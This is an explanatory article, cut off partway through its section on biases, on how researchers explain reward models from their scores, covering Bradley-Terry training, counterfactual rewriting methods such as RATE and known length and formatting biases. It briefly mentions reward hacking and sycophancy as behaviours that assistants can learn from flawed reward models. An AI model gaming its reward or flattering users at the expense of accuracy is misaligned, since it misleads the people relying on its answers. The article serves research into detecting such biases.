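# Reward model interpretability: explaining from behaviour what reward models have learned

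## What a reward model is and what it means to explain one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that response. Some papers call it a preference model. Companies that build AI assistants train reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The assistant then learns to produce responses that score highly. If the reward model adds points for length or compliments, the assistant can learn to write longer or more complimentary responses, and the score doesn't show which features of a response raised it. Reward model interpretability is the attempt to find out what these networks have learned to score highly, and why.

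Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

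### Preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt, with one labelled as preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In Anthropic's early work, workers held conversations with a model and rated pairs of possible answers on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that Anthropic's researchers then reduced these ratings to binary labels before training, so slight and strong preferences counted the same. Meta tried to keep the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2 by adding a margin to the training formula, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

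The label is also only relative, so a "chosen" answer may be better than the alternative shown and still be wrong. According to *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed. They also have many dimensions, including helpfulness and honesty, which the reward model has to compress into one number.

### From comparisons to scores

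To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, the base model, and attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. They train the result with a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that people prefer A as

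P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would choose A in about 82% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%.

Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the label. In the example, the loss is about 0.20 if the worker chose A and about 1.70 if the worker chose B. In the second case, the training step pushes much harder to raise B's score relative to A's.

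Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves a more general result: adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best behaviour for an assistant trained on the scores. If a recipe scores 2.0 and a poem written for another prompt scores 0.5, this does not mean that the recipe is better, because the training data never compared them. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws the same lesson from the classical theory of such models, in which comparisons of scores are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. The safe quantity to interpret is therefore the difference in score between responses to the same prompt.

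A reward model "prefers" one response to another in the sense that it assigns it a higher score. A good fit to the data does not show that people would prefer the same response on reflection. A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so if the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of choosing A over B are 1, and those of B over C are also 1, it can reproduce both only if the log-odds of A over C are 2. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the general condition that log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Choices made out of habit can meet this condition as well as careful judgements can. If inattentive labellers systematically fall back on familiar formats or concise answers, Bradley-Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly, and they will rank the worse response higher whenever the habit outweighs the difference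 in quality that the labellers noticed. The paper shows that, without further assumptions, comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they default to.

### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the assistant being trained generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to one prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the assistant's weights.

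Both procedures select for whatever raises the score, so a small quirk can have a large effect. If sixteen responses are about equally good and one opens with a compliment that adds half a point to its score, that one is chosen. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward models as proxies for what the designer wants, and warn that a poorly made reward function can lead to reward hacking, getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, is a familiar example in assistants. It can begin with the labellers, and Lambert counts it among the biases that reflect problems in people themselves and often fall outside the criteria a company would think to give its annotators. Excessive length and formatting habits arise in a similar way but are easier to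 detect and correct.

### Reward models among other training signals

Reward models no longer dominate the training of assistants as they did when ChatGPT appeared. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a larger process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the latter, a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. This requires no reward model, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both methods to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it published in 2025. After a long stage of training on checkable reasoning problems, a final stage combined such problems with reward models for general preferences.

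Written constitutions and AI feedback mostly change where the labels come from. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model receives two responses and a principle from a written list, and picks the response that fits the principle better. A reward model is then trained on these labels and used to train the assistant, as in ordinary RLHF. AI labels are appealing largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and an AI label less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as the reverse. This matters here because a reward model can learn a systematic bias in its labels.

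Instead of using a model that outputs a single number, developers can prompt a language model to judge responses and explain its verdict, which is known as a generative reward model, or to grade each response against a checklist written for that prompt. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, finds that generative reward models are growing in popularity but that single scores remain the most common format because they are simple and suit reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, generative reward models tend to perform worse than dedicated reward models on benchmarks. It is hard to tell from outside how much the newest commercial assistants rely on each signal, and even the balance between human and AI preference data in them is unknown.

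### What counts as an explanation

Behavioural analysis means explaining a reward model from its inputs and scores alone. The researcher chooses responses or alters them, often by having a language model rewrite them, and records how the scores change. Other researchers study the network's internal activity as it computes a score. Behavioural analysis requires less access, since anyone who can obtain scores can do it, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

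Accuracy benchmarks also use only inputs and scores, but they measure something narrower. RewardBench (2024), the most widely used, measures how often a reward model scores the better response in a pair above the worse one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original, and the best reached 84.1%. These scores don't show what a model relied on, and it might have picked the right answer because that answer was longer. The ties domain comes closest to behavioural analysis because it tests whether a reward model has arbitrary favourites among equally correct answers to questions such as "Name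 a color of the rainbow".

Benchmark accuracy does not consistently predict even how useful a reward model will be. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models through best-of-N sampling with 16 candidates per prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results. They then trained assistants against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In this test, benchmark scores separated poor reward models from decent ones but did little more, since reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar assistants. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the assistant came from different base models, however well the reward model had scored. The link looks weaker still for personalised preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with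 PPO results, and the two benchmarks it compares itself with had lower correlations.

Another approach is to build a reward model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) review several such designs in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* and caution that they can reduce performance. Behavioural analysis instead studies an existing reward model without changing its design.

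An explanation may concern one score or a general preference, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. For example, deleting an apology from a particular response might raise its score by half a point. This shows that the apology lowered that response's score, but not that the reward model generally gives lower scores to responses with apologies, because the same deletion could lower the score where the user had a real complaint. A claim about a general preference needs evidence from many prompts, and it holds only for prompts of the kind tested.

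An explanation also needs evidence of cause. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a car whose dashboard brake indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A system that learns from watching the driver may come to reward braking when the light is on, although the light is not why the driver brakes. A researcher studying a reward model can make the same mistake. If high-scoring responses tend to be long, the length itself may raise the score, or long responses may contain more detail, and the detail may raise it. To find out which, the researcher has to change the length while holding the detail as constant as possible.

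### Early work on games and simulated tasks

The first studies of learned reward functions looked at settings without language, such as the small grid worlds and Atari games used by Michaud and colleagues. They formed hypotheses using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that the score is most sensitive to. They then tested these hypotheses with handmade counterfactual inputs, which might never occur naturally.

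In one grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. The learned reward function matched the true one closely on ordinary data, but the saliency map suggested that the function was responding only to the picture after each move. The researchers guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if none was. When they removed the goal block, the function returned a value close to 1, as though the agent had succeeded. When they added a second goal block and placed the agent on the first, it returned about 0. In the Atari game Seaquest, the most salient region was the on-screen score display, where the network could predict reward by detecting a change in the digits.

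These were causal findings about the score, but they did not settle how an agent trained on it would behave. Agents trained on the grid-world function that the researchers had found to be faulty did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a world with two goals, where the function's outputs were badly wrong. But the researchers could imagine it failing completely in a world with an object that destroys all the goal blocks, because the function would reward an agent for seeking out that object.

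Reward functions are hard to explain partly because ones that look very different can make the same behaviour optimal. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) presents a method that simplifies a reward function before plotting it. The method assigns every state a number, its potential, and adds to the reward the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so the ranking of possible behaviours stays the same. (For the same reason, adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change how those responses rank.) An optimiser searches the equivalent versions for the simplest, for instance one that is zero almost everywhere. The method only requires querying the reward function, and it recovered simple rewards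 that the researchers had obscured. In grid worlds, reward functions learned from comparisons stayed noisy even after simplification. Jenner and Gleave took the remaining noise, there and in a simulated driving task, as a sign of real errors in what the networks had learned.

Wehner and colleagues wrote a program that generates counterfactuals automatically. It takes a stretch of an agent's behaviour, generates an alternative from the same starting point, and presents both with their average rewards. It searches for alternatives that meet six criteria, including a large difference in reward and a close resemblance to the original. To measure how informative these pairs are, the researchers trained a neural network on 800 of them as a stand-in for a human reader, then had it predict the rewards of unseen behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the reward function's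 true outputs, well above the result for randomly generated alternatives but far from a full account of the function. The test covered only one reward function in one grid world, and no people read the explanations.

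## Testing one attribute at a time with rewritten responses

Responses with a given attribute usually differ from those without it in other ways too, so comparing the average scores of the two groups cannot show what the attribute does. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative responses also contain more typos and untidier formatting. Positive responses could then score higher on average even if sentiment had no effect. Collecting more responses doesn't help, because the new negative ones will have more typos too. The averages also mix scores from different prompts, and those scores have no common scale.

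### Counterfactual pairs

A better comparison uses two versions of the same response that differ in one attribute only. This is a counterfactual pair. If Y(1) is the version with the attribute, Y(0) the version without it, X the prompt and R the reward model's score, the average causal effect of the attribute is

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where E means the average over prompts and responses, and ATE stands for "average treatment effect", the usual name in statistics. If adding a closing compliment changes the score by 0.2, 0.6 and −0.2 in three pairs, the average effect is 0.2, although in one pair the compliment did harm.

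A researcher can also average only over responses that originally had the attribute, which measures the effect of removing it, or only over those that lacked it, which measures the effect of adding it. Reber and colleagues found that these two averages can differ substantially, so it matters which one a study reports.

In practice a dataset contains only one member of each pair, so the other has to be written. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal textual counterfactuals intractable and approximates them by having a language model rewrite the response, with instructions to change one attribute and as little else as possible. It is also not obvious how much else should stay the same. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) separates the effect of an attribute alone from its "natural" effect, which includes the effect of other language that tends to come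 with it. If apologies tend to come with hedged wording, for instance, the isolated effect shows whether the apology itself changes the score, while the natural effect may be a better guide to what happens when an assistant starts to apologise more.

### Contrastive explanations

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used rewritten responses to explain single comparisons. They asked which changes to two responses to a prompt would reverse the reward model's preference.

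The researchers fixed a list of 15 attributes in advance. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which attributes might explain the preferences in their test comparisons, merged similar answers and compared the result with attributes in existing datasets. Four attributes concern what the response offers the user: correctness, relevance, helpfulness and informativeness. Seven concern how it is written: clarity, verbosity, coherence, engagement, complexity, assertiveness and appropriateness (which covers politeness and sarcasm). The other four are harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and whether the response avoids a direct answer. Each attribute has a one-line definition; sensitivity, for example, concerns personal or private information. Some definitions overlap, and those of clarity and coherence both cover whether the response is clear.

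For each comparison the method then runs as follows:

1. The rewriter, also GPT-4o, reads the prompt, both responses and their scores, and lists the words in a response that are relevant to each attribute.
2. For one attribute at a time, it makes the preferred response worse or the other response better, centring its changes on the listed words. This produces 15 rewrites of each response.
3. The reward model scores every rewrite, and the researchers compare it with the opposing original.

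If the reward model preferred A to B, a worsened version A′ flips the preference when r(A′) < r(B), and an improved version B′ flips it when r(B′) > r(A). Jiang and colleagues call a rewrite that flips the preference a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual. (Their "counterfactual" is narrower than "counterfactual pair", which doesn't require a flip.) One of their prompts is a request for advice about a school exam. The preferred response still scored higher than the other response when the rewriter made it vague, though its score fell, but it scored lower than the other when the rewriter made it encourage cheating. In that comparison, harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness.

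The researchers tested three small open reward models: versions v1 and v2 of DeBERTa-large, with 0.4 billion parameters each, and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. They used 150 comparisons each from HelpSteer2 and from the "helpful" and "harmless" parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The method could reverse a model's preference both by worsening the preferred response and by improving the less preferred one for 80% of the helpful comparisons, 69% of the harmless ones and 33% of those from HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer. Two methods that rewrote responses without a target attribute did this for at most 26%, mainly because they rarely improved the less preferred response enough.

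Without the instruction to stay near the listed words, edits became much heavier. On the helpful data, the share of comparisons in which each response had at least one rewrite that did not flip the preference fell from 74% to 13%. When nearly every rewrite flips the preference, the flips no longer show which attributes matter.

### From single comparisons to a model's sensitivity

To describe a reward model's general behaviour, Jiang and colleagues measure how often the rewrite for each attribute flips the model's preference, which they call the preference flip rate. They drew 500 comparisons from each dataset, kept those on which all three reward models agreed, and gave all three the same rewrites.

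On the harmless data, v2 reacted most to responses rewritten to be worse on harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity or neutrality. Its ranking of the 15 attributes had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with v1's and 0.10 with Pythia's, while v1's and Pythia's rankings had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. Only v2 had been trained on this dataset, so the method detected a difference that was to be expected.

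A flip rate depends on how far apart the two scores were before the rewrite, so it doesn't measure an attribute's average causal effect. A rewrite that lowers a score by 1 will flip a pair that was 0.5 apart but not a pair that was 2 apart. The rate also depends on how drastically the rewriter edits for each attribute, and the rewriter was prompted to make the response better or worse overall as well as on the attribute. Comparisons between reward models on the same rewrites are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between attributes. A reward model's sensitivity to an attribute also depends on whether the rewrite makes the response worse or better. The correlation between the attribute rankings from worsened and improved responses ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 across reward models.

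Jiang and colleagues also picked out individual comparisons that best matched the general pattern. In one, v1 and v2 both preferred a response that withheld details about the owner of a phone number. v1's preference flipped for five attributes, including appropriateness and assertiveness, but v2's flipped only for sensitivity and informativeness. The researchers conclude that v1 did not identify the privacy concern and that v2's preference had a more trustworthy basis. This conclusion is a little strong, since v1's preference flipped for sensitivity too. The evidence shows only that v1's preference was easier to flip by changing other attributes.

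In a second example, a user had asked about betting on dog fights, and the preferred response deflected the question. The rewriter inserted "the hell" to make the response less appropriate, and v2's score went up. The researchers then collected 110 comparisons in which the rewriter had added the same phrase to deflecting responses such as "What do you mean?" Pythia preferred the rude version in 75% of them, v2 in 56% and v1 in 51%. Two stronger reward models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%. Inserting two words leaves most of a response unchanged, so these are close to true counterfactual pairs, and there are enough of them to support a general claim about that phrase.

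A fixed list of attributes cannot reveal a preference for an attribute that isn't on it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from generating new explanations for each pair. Another problem, shared by all methods that rely on rewriting, is that the rewriter may change things it was told to leave alone.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to change one attribute of a response "but change *nothing* else". It nearly always corrected typos anyway. It also sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, until the researchers told it not to. Someone reading the rewrites can fairly easily tell whether the target attribute has changed, but small shifts in grammar or tone are harder to notice.

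To detect such shifts, the researchers had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF and then reverse it back. If only sentiment had changed, the final scores should have had the same distribution as the original ones, but the scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, were distributed differently.

Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), leaves the original response out of the comparison. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of response y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. The obvious approach, with a single rewrite, compares the original with its rewrite:

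- if y has the attribute: R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks it: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y)

RATE replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

- if y has the attribute: R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks it: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The estimate is the average of these differences over the dataset. The rewriter has now produced both texts in each comparison, so if it always fixes typos, neither text has any.

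The proof that this method works divides the features of a response into three groups: the target attribute W, the features Z that rewriting never changes, and the features ξ that it may also change. The proof requires two assumptions.

The first is that the direction of the rewrite makes no difference to ξ. After any rewrite, these features are a random draw from one fixed distribution, whether the rewriter was adding the attribute or removing it. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts, one depending on W and Z and the other on ξ:

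R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

For a response that started with the attribute, let ξ′ be the disturbed features after the first rewrite and ξ″ those after the second. The expected difference is then

[R₁(x, 1, Z) + E R₂(x, ξ″)] − [R₁(x, 0, Z) + E R₂(x, ξ′)]

Since ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the two R₂ terms have the same average and cancel, leaving R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z), the effect of the attribute. The rewriter can make different mistakes each time, as long as their average effect on the score is the same. Reber and colleagues offer the two assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can in principle give a correct answer.

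### A worked example

In an invented example, suppose a reward model gives a certain answer 2.0 points for its content, adds 0.3 if the answer ends with a compliment and subtracts 1.0 if it contains typos. The original answer has both the compliment and the typos, and the rewriter fixes typos whatever it is asked to do.

| Version | Compliment | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 1.3 |
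| First rewrite (remove compliment) | No | No | 2.0 |
| Second rewrite (restore compliment) | Yes | No | 2.3 |

The single-rewrite estimate is 1.3 − 2.0 = −0.7, which suggests that compliments lower the score. The double-rewrite estimate is 2.3 − 2.0 = +0.3, the true effect.

If the original had typos but no compliment, it would score 1.0 and its first rewrite would score 2.3. The single-rewrite estimate would be +1.3, which is far too high, while the double-rewrite estimate would still be +0.3. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of original, the two single-rewrite errors would cancel. If 80% of the originals started with a compliment, the single-rewrite average would be 0.8 × (−0.7) + 0.2 × 1.3 = −0.3, when the true effect is +0.3.

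Double rewriting doesn't remove errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter also makes the wording warmer whenever it adds a compliment, and the warmer wording adds another 0.4 to the score. The second rewrite then scores 2.7, and the estimate rises to 0.7, more than twice the true effect.

In one of the samples that Reber and colleagues publish, the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length have opposite signs. An answer explaining why people shake their limbs after stretching scored 0.113. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.127, and its shortened version of that text scored 0.138. Lengthening raised the score by 0.013 according to the single-rewrite estimate but lowered it by 0.011 according to the double-rewrite estimate. The shortened text may have scored higher than the original because it reads more smoothly.

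### The validation experiments

Nobody knows the true effect of most attributes on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues built tests in which they could be fairly sure of the effect. The first test used whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an open reward model.

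One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made it start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Over the whole dataset, the comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE stayed close to zero.

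The second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should again be close to zero. The researchers resampled the reviews to strengthen the link between length and positive sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the link strengthened, the difference in average scores changed greatly. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not.

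In both tests the right answer was approximately zero, so an estimator that shrank real effects would also have passed. A third test partly addresses this. The researchers measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores in 5,148 examples from the HelpSteer dataset while strengthening the link between helpfulness and complexity. They expected the effect to be positive and stay constant, and RATE's estimate stayed much closer to constant than the comparison of averages did. But they didn't know how large the effect should be, so the test can't show whether RATE's estimate was the right size.

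On real reward models, comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Double rewriting is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

### Where the cancellation can fail

There is some evidence that rewriters are better at adding a behaviour than removing one. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini add or remove a described behaviour in 50 response pairs, and had language models grade each edit from 1 to 10. With GPT-5-mini as the grader, simple requests to add a behaviour averaged 9.38 and requests to remove one averaged 7.97. With GPT-4.1-mini, the averages were 9.44 and 8.43. The grades cover both whether the target changed and whether the rest stayed the same, so they don't isolate the unwanted changes that matter to RATE, but they suggest that the direction of the edit can matter. The gap nearly closed when He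 and colleagues first discarded behaviours that did not clearly distinguish the two responses and then pointed the rewriter to the relevant passages (9.60 and 9.32 from GPT-5-mini).

The second rewrite also starts from text that a language model has already rewritten, so its side effects may differ from those of the first. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of language models and found that properties such as toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length can drift towards particular values. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly used chains of translations, found that small changes in phrasing and fact accumulate, but that restrictive prompts and limits on the model's randomness reduce them. RATE uses only two rewrites, far fewer than a long chain, but any drift between the first and the second becomes part of its estimate.

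Another option is to avoid free rewriting. *DynaCF* (2026) alters responses with simple substitutions and fixed rules, keeps only results close enough to the original, and requires mathematical and code examples to preserve key elements such as numbers. This gives tighter control, but such rules suit surface features and would be hard to write for an attribute like empathy. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, accepts imperfect rewrites and derives a limit on the error they can cause. The limit grows with the size of both accidental changes to the content being evaluated and extra changes beyond the intended attribute.

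Some problems come from the attribute itself. The instructions "more helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" produce different rewrites, so they test slightly different attributes. Some attributes also don't apply to every response. One response in HH-RLHF asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were the same size or perfectly square. It had no clear sentiment to reverse, and after two rewrites it referred to clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

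### When the attribute is most of the response

Correctness is harder to test this way, though sometimes a small edit is enough. *RM-Bench* (2024) used a language model to insert factual errors into correct answers to general questions, and human annotators checked both versions. Of 519 prompts, 183 passed the checks. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) inserted a false statement into one copy of a long response and a similar but true statement at the same place in the other. As in RATE, both texts being compared are edited, so any awkwardness caused by the insertion should affect both.

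Results from such edits may not carry over to ordinary mistakes. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had the most trouble when wrong answers contained only errors that language models had made naturally, and less trouble when the model had been prompted to make subtle errors. A reward model that reacts strongly to planted errors may therefore react less to the errors that assistants actually make. The position of an error can also matter, as the single-score reward model that Huang and colleagues examined detected errors more accurately towards the end of a response.

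Local edits can't change correctness alone when a response contains reasoning. In one example published by He and colleagues, the task is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The answer is −1, but RM-Mistral-7B gave the higher score, 4.8, to a response that reaches 24 in two tidy steps. If a rewriter corrects only the final number, the answer contradicts the working above it, so the response becomes less coherent as well as correct. If the rewriter redoes the calculation instead, almost every line changes.

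A second rewrite doesn't solve this. A rewriter asked to make the corrected solution wrong again has no record of the original mistake and might introduce a more obvious one. There are far more ways to get this equation wrong than right, so what else changes is likely to depend on the direction of the rewrite. RATE's first assumption rules this out. Huang and colleagues left reasoning tasks out of their insertion test because an inserted error would disrupt the logical flow.

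The helpfulness rewrites that Reber and colleagues publish show a similar problem. A user had asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response, which listed five, scored 0.102. The unhelpful rewrite, "Here are some songs from the 2000s", scored 0.059. The second rewrite was supposed to restore the helpfulness, but it added a friendly opening and still named no songs. It scored 0.068. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is 0.043 and RATE's is 0.009, about a fifth as large, so the correction removed most of the effect it was supposed to measure.

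Rewriting a response twice can even reverse the sign of the measured effect. GPT-4o reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety, which had scored 0.164, to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When it tried to make that helpful again, it wrote a request for more details, which scored 0.040. In three of the eight randomly drawn helpfulness examples that the paper prints, the version with restored helpfulness scored lower than the unhelpful one. Eight examples are too few to tell us much about the average, but they show how RATE could understate the effect of an attribute that consists mostly of content.

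Gui and Veitch (2022) point out in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* that separating an attribute from everything else in a text requires examples with and without that attribute for every combination of the other features. If those features include the whole text, no such examples exist, because the text determines whether it is polite or rude. Similarly, the question and the claims in an answer together determine whether the answer is correct. To test correctness, a researcher therefore has to decide which features to hold constant, such as length, format and tone, and let the claims vary.

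Even then, it can be unclear which change moved the score. He and colleagues tested the behaviour "directly answers the question before providing additional context" on a response to "Why can cattle fly?" that suggested cattle have wings and then denied that they can fly. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The new sentence made the response more direct, but it also supplied a clear and correct answer that had been missing. To separate the effects of directness and correctness, a researcher could add an equally direct but false opening, such as "Yes, cattle can fly", and compare the two scores.

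## Known biases in length, formatting, flattery and confidence

A bias in a reward model is a consistent preference that people, or a judge standing in for them, do not endorse. Favouring longer answers is a bias when the extra length is padding, but not when it makes the answers more complete. Showing a bias therefore requires both a measurement of how much an attribute changes the score and a standard for how much it should. Researchers suspected all the biases below before testing for them, whereas automated searches find biases that nobody had named.

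### When a preference counts as a bias

One possible standard for an unbiased reward model is that an attribute such as formatting should make no difference to its preferences. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected responses that contained bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links or an affirmative tone. They made a copy of each response with only the relevant feature removed and had reward models compare the two versions. They expected an unbiased model to favour the version with the feature in about 50% of pairs. But a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, so some preference for lists may be justified.

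Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used human votes as the standard instead. They made pairs of responses that differed in length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, using the double rewriting introduced in RATE. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute. A model's "skew" is the share of pairs in which it favours the version with more of the attribute, and it should be close to the human share. The "miscalibration rate" is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

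The two standards can lead to opposite verdicts. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, which would be a strong bias if the right figure were 50%. But people also preferred structure, and the models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any attribute. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with the majority in more than half of pairs, which is worse than chance. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across all five attributes.

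When questions have right answers, a reward model's scores can be judged by correctness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* for five reward models: an older one based on DeBERTa and four recent ones that score near the top of RewardBench 2, either overall or for their size. By their standard, a reward model may score a correct answer lower for being padded, but should still score it above a wrong one.

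### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced the longer answers that assistants give after RLHF to the reward models. Researchers had long noticed the effect but mostly blamed the training algorithm. The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets and sorted the responses from before and after training into groups of similar length. Higher scores within a group would reflect improvements other than length. Such improvements accounted for 27% of the gain in reward on a set of dialogues and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, but only 2% on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open-ended questions.

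Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded closeness to a target length. Language models standing in for human annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT assistant to the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the assistant trained on the learned reward model. On the dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63% respectively. The simulated annotators may have favoured length, but this cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer WebGPT answers, which won only 48% of comparisons.

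This work showed how closely reward followed length, but not how much of the preference was undeserved. Fein and colleagues tested the effect of padding alone, using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer and a wrong one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words without changing the result. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The last column gives the rate after a correction described below.

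| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Padded answer wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they had similar lengths, so its 83.7% score on padded answers reflects a preference for longer answers. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and padding the correct answer made them choose it 7 to 25 percentage points less often. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

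A plain correlation would not have shown this. On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, the scores of all four newer models still rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, possibly because longer responses there tend to be better. However, clumsy rewriting may explain part of the drop in the padding experiment, since the padded answer is a rewrite while the wrong answer is an original.

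### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues tested 200 pairs for each formatting feature. ArmoRM favoured the version with bold text in 98% of pairs but showed almost no preference on lists, at 50.5%. FsfairX favoured bold text in 95.5% of pairs, lists in 68.5% and emojis in only 15%. Because of such differences, a result for one reward model is weak evidence about another.

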